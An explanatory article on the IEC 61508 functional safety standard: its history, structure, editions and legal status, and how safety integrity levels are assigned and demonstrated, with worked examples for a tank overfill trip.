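# IEC 61508: the functional safety standard and its safety integrity levels

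## Where the standard came from and how it is organised

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. They might shut down a chemical reactor before it overheats, or stop a machine when someone opens its guard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva body whose members are national committees, published the standard in seven parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. The 2010 edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is the one in force. A third edition had reached its last formal stage by late 2026.

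### Functional safety

IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) defines functional safety as the part of equipment's overall safety that depends on a device or system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power when the motor overheats provides functional safety, because it detects the heat and acts on it. Special insulation that withstands high temperatures could protect against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. Electric shock from the equipment itself also falls outside the subject. Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, list it among the "primary causes of danger" that older standards already covered well.

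The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged solid cover. Lifting the cover to clean the blade cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis establishes what the system must do. For example, the brake might have to trigger by the time the cover has risen 5 mm, and the blade might have to stop within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable the system must be. It must be more dependable if a failure could take off the operator's hand than if it could only leave a bruise, and if the operator lifts the cover many times a day rather than less than once a month. For this machine, IEC chooses safety integrity level 2.

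That example illustrates most of the standard's vocabulary. The machine is the equipment under control, the thing that poses the hazard. Stopping the blade when the cover rises is the safety function. The safety-related system includes everything needed to carry out that function, so it covers the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty power switches), the motor and the brake, since even a flawless switch is no use if the brake is worn. Because this system relies on electrical parts, it is an E/E/PE (electrical, electronic or programmable electronic) system. Safety integrity is the likelihood that the safety function works satisfactorily when needed. The standard grades it in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4.

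A designer should consider other ways of removing or reducing a hazard before using an interlock. IEC gives "primary importance" to these, which include inherently safe design. If nobody ever needs to reach the blade, a fixed enclosure may be enough, without having to detect anything or switch anything off.

### Random and systematic failure

The ILO Encyclopaedia article *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which follows an early draft of the standard, distinguishes between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation. Components wear out at different rates, so nobody can predict when a given unit will fail, but engineers can estimate how often such units fail on average. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance,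 and it happens again whenever the same circumstances arise. Reliability figures such as mean time between failures usually leave out systematic failures.

Wilson and Black describe a systematic failure at a chemical plant where a computer controlled a batch reactor. The specification required the computer to hold every controlled variable constant and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer also had to increase the flow of cooling water just after the operators added catalyst. One day a fault arose at that moment. The computer held the cooling water at its old, low flow, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents to the atmosphere. The computer had worked as programmed. The plant's owners had commissioned a hazard analysis, but either it was not thorough enough or the analysts had made wrong assumptions about how the programmer would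 read the design.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the primary cause in 60% of them was present before the system entered service. In *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, Brazendale (1995) traced most of the failures to inadequate specifications. Spare components and better parts do little to correct a flawed specification. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, but studies of software pointed the same way, and the finding strongly influenced what the standard's drafters chose to regulate.

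### Why programmable electronics troubled regulators

Process plants had used computers for years to run their operations but left protection to simpler devices. Brazendale mentions vents, relief valves and relay circuits, including the trips that stop a storage tank from overfilling. Computers could check critical components far more often than a technician could, and give operators better information. During the 1980s companies increasingly used computers for safety functions, but the early results were often poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists badly planned introductions, inadequate safety requirements, shoddy installation and documents that did not match what was in the plant.

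Better workmanship could fix much of that, but even a computer doing a very simple safety job would still be too complex for anyone to work out every way it might fail or test everything it might do. A controller with 40 on/off inputs, for example, has about a trillion possible input combinations, and trying each one once at a thousand tests a second would take roughly 35 years. Those tests would not account for the order and timing of input changes or what the program has stored in memory, all of which can matter. With a relay circuit, by contrast, an engineer can often list the ways each component fails and work through the consequences on paper.

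A test will reveal a systematic error if it happens to recreate the right conditions, but nobody knows beforehand which conditions those are. Wilson and Black overstate this problem when they write that testing will not reveal a systematic error, and IEC still calls testing essential. But as Brazendale argued, a test at the end of development was no longer enough to show that a system was safe, so the emphasis had to move to preventing mistakes throughout design, construction and maintenance. This is why a standard about electronics devotes so much space to procedures, documents and people's competence.

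### From an HSE booklet to draft IEC 1508

The HSE responded with a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Both dates come from Brazendale, who worked at the HSE. Readers of the guidelines told the HSE that they wanted a generic standard that would serve any industry.

Germany was developing its own standard at the same time. The ILO Encyclopaedia refers to a 1990 draft standard from DIN, the German standards institute. The related document, VDE 0801, was a *Vornorm*, a prestandard that DIN publishes for provisional use. There is some basis for calling it either a draft, as Brazendale still did in 1995, or a published standard, as some later accounts do. Despite its provisional status, the TÜV inspection bodies were already using it to certify programmable controllers for safety work. In the United States, the Instrument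 Society of America and the Center for Chemical Process Safety produced documents for the process industries.

The IEC set up a task group in 1985 to find out whether a general standard was feasible. Ron Bell of the HSE chaired it and, according to a biographical note from Phaedsys, later chaired one of the two working groups that wrote the standard. Working Group 9 dealt with software and Working Group 10 with the system as a whole. They had a draft by February 1991, when Bell and Smith presented it at a conference in Aberdeen in *Overview of Draft IEC International Standard* (1991). The draft's title then covered only programmable electronic systems. By the mid-1990s the draft was numbered IEC 1508 and, according to Wilson and Black, covered technology from relays to computers. In 1997 the IEC added 60000 to its publication numbers, which turned 1508 into 61508.

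The hardest arguments were over issues other than engineering. Wilson and Black report that countries had different laws on risk and different relations between companies and regulators, that industries had different practices, and that owners of existing plants feared having to rebuild them. The working groups mostly got round this by wording the essential requirements so that people could meet them in several ways, and by moving alternatives into advisory annexes. Some countries also objected that safety management was outside the working group's remit. The drafters kept the requirements, reworded some paragraphs and retitled the section "Management of functional safety", the name it still has. One result of this bargaining is that the standard leaves each country's law and policy to settle how much risk is acceptable.

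Insiders wrote nearly all of this history, and Bell, Brazendale and Wilson were all HSE staff. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) places the start of the work about 25 years earlier, around 1980. *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017), which Bell describes as essentially a personal account, places it about 35 years earlier, around 1982. These dates are consistent with each other and with the HSE's booklet, but an account by German or American participants might give the HSE a smaller role.

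### The seven parts and the committee behind them

Parts 1 to 4 are normative, so anyone who claims conformity has to meet their requirements and use their definitions. Parts 5 to 7 contain examples and advice.

| Part | Subject | Kind | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General requirements, from first concept to decommissioning | Normative | 1998 |
| 2 | Requirements for E/E/PE systems, mainly hardware | Normative | 2000 |
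| 3 | Software requirements | Normative | 1998 |
| 4 | Definitions and abbreviations | Normative | 1998 |
| 5 | Example methods for determining SILs | Guidance | 1998 |
| 6 | Guidelines on applying Parts 2 and 3 | Guidance | 2000 |
| 7 | Overview of techniques and measures | Guidance | 2000 |

The software rules were published two years before the hardware rules, an odd order that began during drafting. When Wilson and Black wrote in 1997, Parts 2, 6 and 7 were already a stage behind the others.

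IEC subcommittee 65A, "System aspects", is responsible for the series, and the United Kingdom provides its secretariat. Its parent, technical committee 65, deals with industrial process measurement, control and automation. The subcommittee can write a standard that also applies to railway signals and radiotherapy machines because the IEC has given it a "horizontal safety function" (iTeh, *SC 65A*), which means that it writes on functional safety for all the other committees as well as its own. The draft third edition of Part 1, which the European standards body CENELEC circulated alongside the IEC, lists about twenty other committees with an interest in the text, including those for railways, medical equipment and nuclear instruments (CENELEC, 2025).

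Parts 1 to 4 also have the status of a "basic safety publication". IEC requires its committees to use these four parts "wherever practicable" when they write standards that cover E/E/PE safety-related systems. This requirement puts no direct obligation on manufacturers or plant owners. Wilson and Black took the status to mean something slightly stronger, that other IEC standards "must adopt its principles and approach".

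The standard allows an exemption for low-complexity systems, where engineers know how every component can fail and can fully determine what the system will do under fault conditions. The guide's example is a set of limit switches that operate contactors to cut power to a motor. The guarded blade, in its simplest form, comes close to qualifying. The standard also does not apply where a single E/E/PE system can provide all the necessary protection and its required safety integrity is below SIL 1.

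### Legal standing

Organisations have to follow IEC 61508 only if a contract or regulator requires it, or if a general legal duty is interpreted as requiring it. The foreword to the IEC text describes the commission's publications as "recommendations for international use", and the IEC does not certify compliance.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, but it does not specify what that means for a computer that shuts a valve. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now treats IEC 61508 as a benchmark of good practice, in place of its own 1987 guidelines, and a court can do the same. In a prosecution under the Act, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which is difficult if it ignored the published standard. It is less clear how often judgments have depended on IEC 61508.

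IEC 61508 has a weaker formal status in the European Union. Following a "harmonised" standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity with the relevant EU law, but IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). Companies there still use it widely, probably in good part because of commercial pressure. As early as 2002, Process Engineering's *Safety standards* described suppliers using certification to the standard as a selling point and providing data that let customers build the certified products into their own safety systems.

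### Three editions

The IEC published Part 1 of the first edition on 15 December 1998 and replaced it with the second edition on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 1998; IEC, 2010). The second edition's foreword mentions only a thorough review and many comments, but the changes were substantial. The revision introduced systematic capability, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 for the confidence that a component's protection against systematic failure suits a given SIL. It required suppliers of components for safety systems to provide a safety manual, added material on custom-designed chips, and turned advice on people's competence into a requirement. It also required engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards; the first edition had left deliberate interference out of scope.

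The third edition has taken much longer. The committee draft of Part 1 went out for voting on 14 February 2025, with a deadline of 9 May, and the draft of Part 3, which covers software, followed a week later, according to CENELEC's entry for Part 3 (2025). The IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's catalogue entries for Part 1 (2026), Part 2, Part 3, Part 5 and Part 7. At this stage national committees can approve or reject a text but not rewrite it.

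Those entries still listed the new edition as "in development" in mid-November and gave no result for the vote. There was no sign of publication by early December, so the 2010 edition remains the one to use. Other timetables are out of date. CENELEC's forecast of 7 September 2026 has passed. *Standards Development*, from the British industry group The 61508 Association, still lists the committee draft for early 2026, a year after it went to the vote. The Association's guess of early 2027 for the finished edition may be about right.

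The final draft keeps the seven-part structure but moves the material on semiconductors into a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1. Part 1 gains more detailed requirements on competence and new requirements on how independent the people who check a system must be from those who built it. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function requires and the systematic capability that a component has achieved, which are easy to confuse because their numbering is similar.

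## From hazards to a required safety integrity level

The IEC organises the standard around a safety lifecycle of 16 phases, from the first idea for a plant or machine to its disposal. The first five phases determine the required SIL, before anyone has chosen a sensor or written any software.

### The 16 phases

The final draft of Part 1 (IEC, 1997) sets out the aims, inputs and outputs of each phase. The 2010 edition rearranged phases 9 to 11, and *Functional Safety*, by SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden, gives the current numbering.

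Phases 1 to 5 are analysis. In phase 1, engineers learn what the equipment does, what could make it dangerous, which laws apply and what other equipment stands nearby. In phase 2, they draw a boundary around the equipment and its control system, and decide which outside events and human errors to consider. They identify the hazards and estimate the risks in phase 3, then specify the safety functions and how much each must reduce the risk in phase 4. In phase 5, they divide this risk reduction among the protective measures and assign each safety function its SIL.

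Phases 6 to 13 cover planning, construction and checking. The plans for operation and maintenance (phase 6), validation (phase 7) and installation (phase 8) come before the detailed design because they can affect it. If technicians have to test a shut-off valve every year, for example, the designers must give them a way to do so. Phase 9 turns the overall requirements into a specification for the E/E/PE system, and in phase 10 engineers build it. Phase 11 covers other measures, such as relief valves and containment walls, which are part of the lifecycle although the standard has no rules for making them. The engineers then install the equipment (phase 12) and check it against the requirements from phase 4 (phase 13).

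The last three phases are operation and maintenance (phase 14), modification (phase 15) and decommissioning (phase 16). Anyone modifying the system has to go back to the earliest phase that the change affects. For instance, pumping liquid into a tank faster could leave a shut-off valve too little time to close, so that change would mean reopening the hazard analysis.

Management, verification and independent assessment run alongside all of this. A company may use a different lifecycle if it still meets every objective.

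### The evidence from incidents

The HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents is the best-known evidence for regulating a system's whole life. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from the 1995 edition unchanged. It describes 12 incidents in detail, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), among them a fatal crushing, an amputation and the listing of a drilling rig, and summarises another 22. The HSE assigned each incident's primary cause to one phase:

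| Phase | Share of incidents | Number out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% | 7 |

The often-quoted figure of 60% matches specification and design together. Adding installation raises the share of failures present before the system entered service to about 65%. A fifth of the incidents came from later changes, which is a good reason to send modifications back through the lifecycle.

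Brazendale's warning about the small sample applies even more to single phases, so the figures can't support fine comparisons between them. If the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could still be from about 30% to 60%, but the HSE chose its cases to teach lessons. *Learning from incidents* (2002) describes plans for a successor with more incidents, but the 2003 edition did not add any to the analysis.

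### Hazard and risk analysis

In one example, a pipeline fills a storage tank with flammable liquid. A level control system normally stops the flow. If that system fails, an alarm alerts an operator to close a valve by hand, and if that doesn't work, an automatic trip shuts off the flow. The trip is the safety function that needs a SIL.

The analysts first consider whether they can remove the hazard. If they can't, they look for hazardous events in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and unusual modes of operation. For example, an overflow might be most likely while a technician has the level gauge out of service. For each event they work out the sequences that could lead to it, how likely it is and how much harm it could do.

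This gives the risk from the equipment under control before any protection. The estimate includes the ordinary control system and human factors but leaves out features whose purpose is protection. Engineers might therefore be tempted to claim that the control system is so reliable that the plant barely needs a trip, so the standard limits what they can claim. Unless they treat the control system as safety-related and build it accordingly, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. They must also support the figure they use with data and keep the control system separate from the protective systems.

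One analysis is often not enough. In IEC's example, analysts have considered what happens if a safety-related valve sticks open or closed. Someone later studies the detailed design of the control system and finds that the valve could also oscillate. This could lead to an accident in a way the analysts had not considered, so further analysis is needed.

The next step is to compare the risk with a tolerable level. IEC bases its definition of tolerable risk on "the current values of society" but gives no figure. Companies commonly set a yearly limit on the most exposed worker's risk from all the dangers of the job, and give each hazard a share of it. They usually set a stricter limit for the public. Where one accident could kill many people, they may also limit how often accidents above a given death toll can happen, with stricter limits for higher tolls.

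Suppose the tank's owner limits the most exposed worker's risk of death from overflows to 0.00001 a year, and estimates that an overflow would kill that worker one time in five. The owner can then tolerate 0.00005 overflows a year, or one in 20,000 years. The gap between the unprotected risk and this target is the necessary risk reduction. Engineers can divide it among several kinds of protection. Besides E/E/PE systems, the ILO Encyclopaedia mentions mechanical devices such as relief valves, hydraulic and pneumatic systems, and physical barriers.

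### The SIL tables

The standard measures safety integrity on one of two scales, depending on how often the safety function must act. In low demand mode, the function must act no more than once a year, and the measure is PFDavg, the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. In high demand mode, it must act more than once a year, and in continuous mode it is always at work. Both of these modes use PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

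| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFDavg) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each PFDavg and PFH band includes its lower limit but not its upper one, so a PFDavg of exactly 0.01 falls in SIL 1.

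PFDavg is an average because the risk changes over time. Hidden faults become more likely as time passes after a proof test, a periodic test that reveals dangerous faults that automatic diagnostics miss. The risk is therefore lowest just after a test and highest just before the next one. If the tests are far apart, IEC suggests that a company might also limit the probability of an accident just before a test.

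Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* includes IEC's explanation of why there are two scales. In low demand mode, the accident rate depends on both the demand rate and PFDavg, so engineers divide the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate to get the required PFDavg. In high demand mode, the accident rate equals PFH. For example, a guard interlock that an operator uses many times a day will face a demand within hours of breaking, long before a yearly test could find the fault, so nearly every dangerous failure exposes someone to the hazard and more frequent demands make little difference to the accident rate.

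The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFDavg of 0.1 would allow 0.1 accidents a year, or about 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is the upper limit of SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

The standard does not allow anyone to claim a PFDavg below 0.00001 or a PFH below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single E/E/PE safety-related system, even one with several redundant channels. The PFH limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. IEC considers these limits the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve, and accepts that simple ones might do better. A plant that needs more risk reduction has to add another independent measure or change the process.

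### Setting the tank trip's target

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), one of the example methods in Part 5, starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails. With illustrative figures for the tank:

- The level control fails and overfilling starts 0.1 times a year.
- The alarm, including the operator's response, fails 1 time in 10.
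- The trip therefore faces 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year, or one a century, which is low demand.
- The owner can tolerate 0.00005 overflows a year, so the trip's PFDavg must be at most 0.00005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.005.

A PFDavg of 0.005 is a risk reduction factor of 200, which falls in SIL 2. Multiplied by the alarm's factor of 10, the trip's factor of 200 gives the total reduction of 2,000 that the plant needs. The starting figure of 0.1 a year is also allowed, as it is just above the lowest rate that can be claimed for an ordinary control system, about 0.09 a year.

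The engineers should keep the PFDavg target of 0.005 as well as the SIL 2 label. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.009 would also qualify as SIL 2, but it would allow almost twice as many overflows as the owner can tolerate.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm uses the same gauge as the level control, and a stuck gauge causes half of all overfills. The alarm never sounds in those cases. The trip must then handle 0.05 demands a year from stuck gauges and 0.005 from everything else, so its PFDavg must be no more than about 0.0009. This requires SIL 3, one level higher than if the layers were independent. Someone who copied the usual "1 in 10" for an alarm would miss the increase.

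### The risk graph and the severity matrix

Part 5 also includes methods that need less arithmetic. One is the risk graph, a decision tree with four parameters, which SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden labels C, F, P and W. For the tank, C is how badly an overflow could hurt people, F is how often and how long they are in the area, P is whether they could escape, and W is how likely the overflow is without the trip. C, F and P together determine a row of three possible results, and W determines which of the three applies. The results range from no safety requirement, through the four SILs, to a single E/E/PE system not being enough. Moving W up one category raises the result by one step.

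The method is quick, but categories such as "rare" or "serious" have no definite meaning until someone calibrates the graph by assigning each a range of values that fits the tolerable risk. IEC describes a cautious calibration that meets the target even when every parameter is at the worst end of its range, which few real cases are. If all four ranges span a factor of ten, a case in the middle of each has about a hundredth of the worst-case risk, and the graph could give it a SIL two levels too high. Looser ranges save money but leave some cases with too little protection. A company that uses another industry's graph also adopts that industry's view of tolerable risk, perhaps without noticing.

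The risk graph also has no separate parameter for the alarm, so the team has to account for it when choosing W. Two teams might do that differently.

The severity matrix is even coarser. The team rates the severity and likelihood of the event, counts the independent protective measures and reads the SIL from the matrix. Each extra measure counts as roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. That is right for the tank's alarm, but an alarm in a control room left unattended at night would count the same. So would an alarm that shared the level control's gauge, if the team wrongly counted it as independent.

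LOPA is the best of these three for the tank because its assumptions are explicit. An engineer can challenge an estimate of "1 in 10" more easily than a choice between two boxes, although such estimates can still look more certain than they are.

IEC 61508 does not set the SIL of any particular function or prescribe a method for finding it. Part 5 presents several methods as simplified illustrations, and the choice among them depends on the industry and the circumstances. Two competent teams could therefore assign different SILs to the same trip and both comply. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a later IEC technical report, explains the reasoning behind such assignments in all demand modes. For industries whose hazards are well understood, IEC also lets the writers of sector standards do much of the analysis in advance and build it into a ready-made graph.

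### The ALARP objection

In Britain, the duty to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies even to risks already below a tolerable limit. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, argued that this conflicts with fixing a SIL early. Engineers derive the SIL from a tolerable risk when they write the requirements, but they can't know what is reasonably practicable until they have compared designs and costs. Fixing the SIL early therefore in effect sets how much risk to accept. ALARP is also a continuing duty, so if better equipment becomes cheap ten years later, the owner may have to install it. Redmill asked whether the SIL should then change too.

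Redmill recognised that deriving the SIL from the ALARP level instead would not solve the problem, because the designers would start work without a target.

A fairly good reply is that a SIL sets a minimum, which designers may exceed. IEC 61508 also requires a further hazard and risk analysis whenever a later decision may change the basis of earlier ones, and requires the owner to maintain the results until disposal. If the tank's designers find that a second level sensor costs little and would cut the trip's PFDavg from 0.005 to 0.002, they can add it. The trip would stay in SIL 2, but its owner could show the regulator the lower PFDavg.

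But this reply doesn't fully answer Redmill's point. A fall in the price of sensors may not trigger a new analysis under that clause, because it isn't a decision by the project team. The duty to act on the lower price comes from the law. A British company that stops work once it reaches the required SIL could comply with IEC 61508 and still break the law, so it needs a separate ALARP check during design and again during operation.

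### Functions that act after the accident

The tank trip is a preventive function because it acts before the overflow. A mitigation function, such as a sprinkler, acts afterwards to limit the harm, and the usual methods handle mitigation functions poorly. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) examines automatic smoke extraction in a 6 km twin road tunnel that averages 0.7 fires a year. The tunnel also has manual smoke extraction, automatic and manual fire suppression, and emergency evacuation. These five functions share ten subsystems, and different combinations of failures lead to anything from a temporary closure to deaths.

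LOPA doesn't fit here because it assumes independent layers and a single outcome. Event trees branch at each success or failure after an accident, so they can represent several outcomes, but they too normally assume independence and quickly become unwieldy. Jahanian instead lists all 1,024 combinations of working and failed subsystems, calculates how often a fire would coincide with each one, and assigns the consequences using logical rules. For example, the outcome is catastrophic if smoke extraction and evacuation both fail. The analyst then lowers the PFD of automatic smoke extraction until every class of outcome is within its tolerable frequency.

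With a starting PFD of 0.1, the model gives 0.024 catastrophic fires a year, 24 times the tolerable rate of 0.001. With a PFD of 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 range, the rate falls to 0.000975 and the other classes are also within their limits.

Jahanian's figures also show that ignoring shared equipment would make the required SIL too low. Treating automatic extraction, manual extraction and evacuation as independent and multiplying their failure probabilities would give a starting estimate of about 0.003 catastrophic fires a year instead of 0.024. A target of about 0.03, which is only SIL 1, would then seem good enough. The difference comes mainly from the plant control system, which all three functions need. Even at the final target, its failure accounts for more than half of the remaining catastrophic risk.

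The result depends on some rough inputs, including a 1 in 5 chance that drivers and passengers fail to evacuate properly. Jahanian also adjusted the project's data to protect confidentiality. Mitigation can partly succeed, but a PFD allows only for success or failure, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off, such as 60% of the slats in a ventilation damper opening, and count anything less as a complete failure.

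## Showing that a system meets its level

The tank's owner needs an overfill trip that meets SIL 2 with a PFDavg of at most 0.005. The designers have to show that the trip's hardware fails rarely enough, that the trip has enough redundancy for SIL 2, and that its developers took enough care to keep out design errors. A good result on one of these doesn't make up for a bad result on another.

### Calculating the failure probability

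Suppose one channel of the trip consists of a level transmitter, a logic unit and a shut-off valve. Dangerous faults that its diagnostics miss occur at a constant rate λ of 0.000002 per hour, or about one in 57 years. If T is the time between proof tests, the probability that the channel has failed climbs from zero to about λT before each test, so the average is:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and PFDavg is 0.0088. That is in the SIL 2 band but above the target of 0.005. Testing twice a year halves PFDavg to 0.0044, which meets the target.

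The designers could instead keep the yearly test and add a second channel, so that either one can stop the flow. If the channels failed independently, PFDavg would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. But some causes disable both at once. The liquid might leave the same deposit on both transmitters, for example, or a technician might miscalibrate both. Engineers call this common-cause failure and use β for the fraction of failures that affect both channels. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain the formulas in Part 6, which reduce to this if repairs take no time:

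PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With a β of 10%, independent failures contribute 0.00008 and common-cause failures contribute 0.00088, or about 91% of the total of about 0.00096. In this simple model, a third identical channel would only lower the total to 0.00088, while halving β would lower it to 0.00053. Mounting the transmitters in different places or buying them from different makers may therefore reduce the total more than adding a third transmitter.

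β is harder to estimate than to use. Part 6 has a scoring method, but according to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), engineers typically take the most cautious values without a proper evaluation. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values from operating experience in the petroleum industry.

These formulas also assume that a proof test finds every hidden fault. The Association's example is a high-pressure trip with two valves and three transmitters, two of which must agree. With perfect tests, it reduces risk by a factor of 777. Part 6 requires a β 1.5 times as large for a two-out-of-three arrangement, which lowers the factor to 717. With realistic tests, it falls to 295. The valve test, for instance, finds only 85% of dangerous faults because nobody checks for internal leakage. The rest stay hidden until someone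 restores the valve to as-new condition, which the figures imply happens every ten years.

The same assumptions would change the choice for the tank. If tests find 85% of hidden faults and a full overhaul takes place every ten years, the single channel tested twice a year has a PFDavg of about 0.017, which is only SIL 1. Two channels tested once a year have a PFDavg of about 0.0025 and still meet the target.

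### Limits on the architecture

If the value used for the failure rate λ is low enough, a single cheap valve could pass this calculation for almost any SIL. IEC 61508 therefore requires a minimum level of redundancy, whatever the calculated figure. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Architectural Constraints* that this requirement is meant to prevent overly optimistic figures from justifying too simple a design.

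Redundancy here means hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults a subsystem can have and still perform its safety function. A single valve has a fault tolerance of 0. Two valves, either of which can stop the flow, have a fault tolerance of 1.

Designers can follow either of two routes. Route 1H uses the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected by diagnostics. It also distinguishes type A components, such as valves, whose failure modes engineers fully understand, from type B components, which include anything with a microprocessor. Part 2 gives the highest SIL that each combination allows:

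| Safe failure fraction | Type A, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

The two-channel trip shows why a PFDavg in the SIL 3 band doesn't make a function SIL 3. Its PFDavg, calculated assuming perfect tests, is 0.00096, just inside that band. Suppose its parts have the same safe failure fractions as those in the Association's example, which work out at 67% for the valves and 72% for the transmitters. Two such valves could serve a SIL 3 function, but two such transmitters, being type B, could serve only SIL 2. The whole function would then be limited to SIL 2, because its SIL can be no higher than that of its weakest subsystem. Even the PFDavg would fall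 outside the SIL 3 band if β were 10.5% instead of 10%.

The safe failure fraction has the odd flaw of rewarding equipment for shutting the plant down needlessly. In the Association's data, the valve assembly has 3.9 safe failures per million hours, 0.4 detected dangerous ones and 2.1 undetected dangerous ones. A better valve with half as many safe failures would be exactly as dangerous, but its fraction would drop from 67% to 53% and it would lose a SIL. At SIL 3, a fraction below 60% means using three valves in series instead of two. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, notes that designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove at least 60% to save the cost of the extra valve.

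Route 2H does not use the fraction. It requires a fault tolerance of 1 for SIL 3 and allows 0 for SIL 2 in low demand mode. Field data must give 90% confidence in the failure figures, and Type B parts must detect at least 60% of their dangerous failures. With good enough data, the two-channel trip could pass this check for SIL 3, although Route 1H limits it to SIL 2. The certification company exida prefers Route 2H because, according to its *Criteria for the Application of IEC 61508:2010 Route 2H*, the route gives a realistic SIL without "artificial redundancy". This criticism of Route 1H is fair, but exida also maintains failure-rate databases that it uses for Route 2H.

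### Systematic capability

The calculation covers only random hardware failures. In the Association's example, the programmable logic contributes only about 0.15% of the calculated failure probability, assuming perfect tests, but that figure excludes systematic failures, including every error in its software.

IEC deals with these through systematic capability (SC). A SIL 2 function normally needs elements of at least SC 2. A supplier can show this in three ways:

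- Route 1S: the supplier developed the element according to the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults.
- Route 2S: the element has proved itself in use.
- Route 3S, for existing software only: an assessor examines software whose developers did not follow the standard, and the supplier fills the gaps in the evidence.

For a claim that software is proven in use, the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), calls for auditable records of how many copies are running, a full fault history and a similar pattern of use in the new application. Sales of untraceable blocks of licences don't count, because nobody knows whether they are in use. The supplier must also allow for faults that customers never reported, and justify adding together the operating hours of different versions. According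 to IEC, the third edition of the standard revises the guidance on such claims in Part 7, with new explanations and examples.

Two independent elements can together reach a systematic capability one level higher than either has alone, provided the safety function fails only when there are separate errors in both. Two identical transmitters don't qualify, because they run the same software and contain the same errors. Redmill objected to the saying that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", which came from a British defence standard with strict rules on independence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows a similar combination, also with conditions.

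### Software

Part 3 requires a software lifecycle in which each phase has defined inputs and outputs. Developers derive the software's requirements from those of the whole system, then design, write and test the software in modules before combining it with the hardware. They verify the output of each phase and finally validate the software against its safety requirements. If safety software shares a processor with other software, all the software counts as safety-related unless the developers can show that the two are adequately independent.

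Tables in Part 3 list techniques for each phase and grade them by SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Developers may leave out a highly recommended technique if they justify an alternative. An informal scale of rigour accompanies the tables. R1 involves few or no objective acceptance criteria, R2 involves objective criteria such as measured test coverage, and R3 involves systematic reasoning such as a mathematical proof. The 61508 Association's guide shows how the demands grow:

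| SIL | Writing the software requirements | Rigour | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structured ordinary language may be enough | R1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Structured ordinary language may be enough | R1 | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Semi-formal methods, specification tools and traceability highly recommended | R2 where available | Independent department or organisation |
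| 4 | Formal methods also highly recommended | Highest available | Independent organisation |

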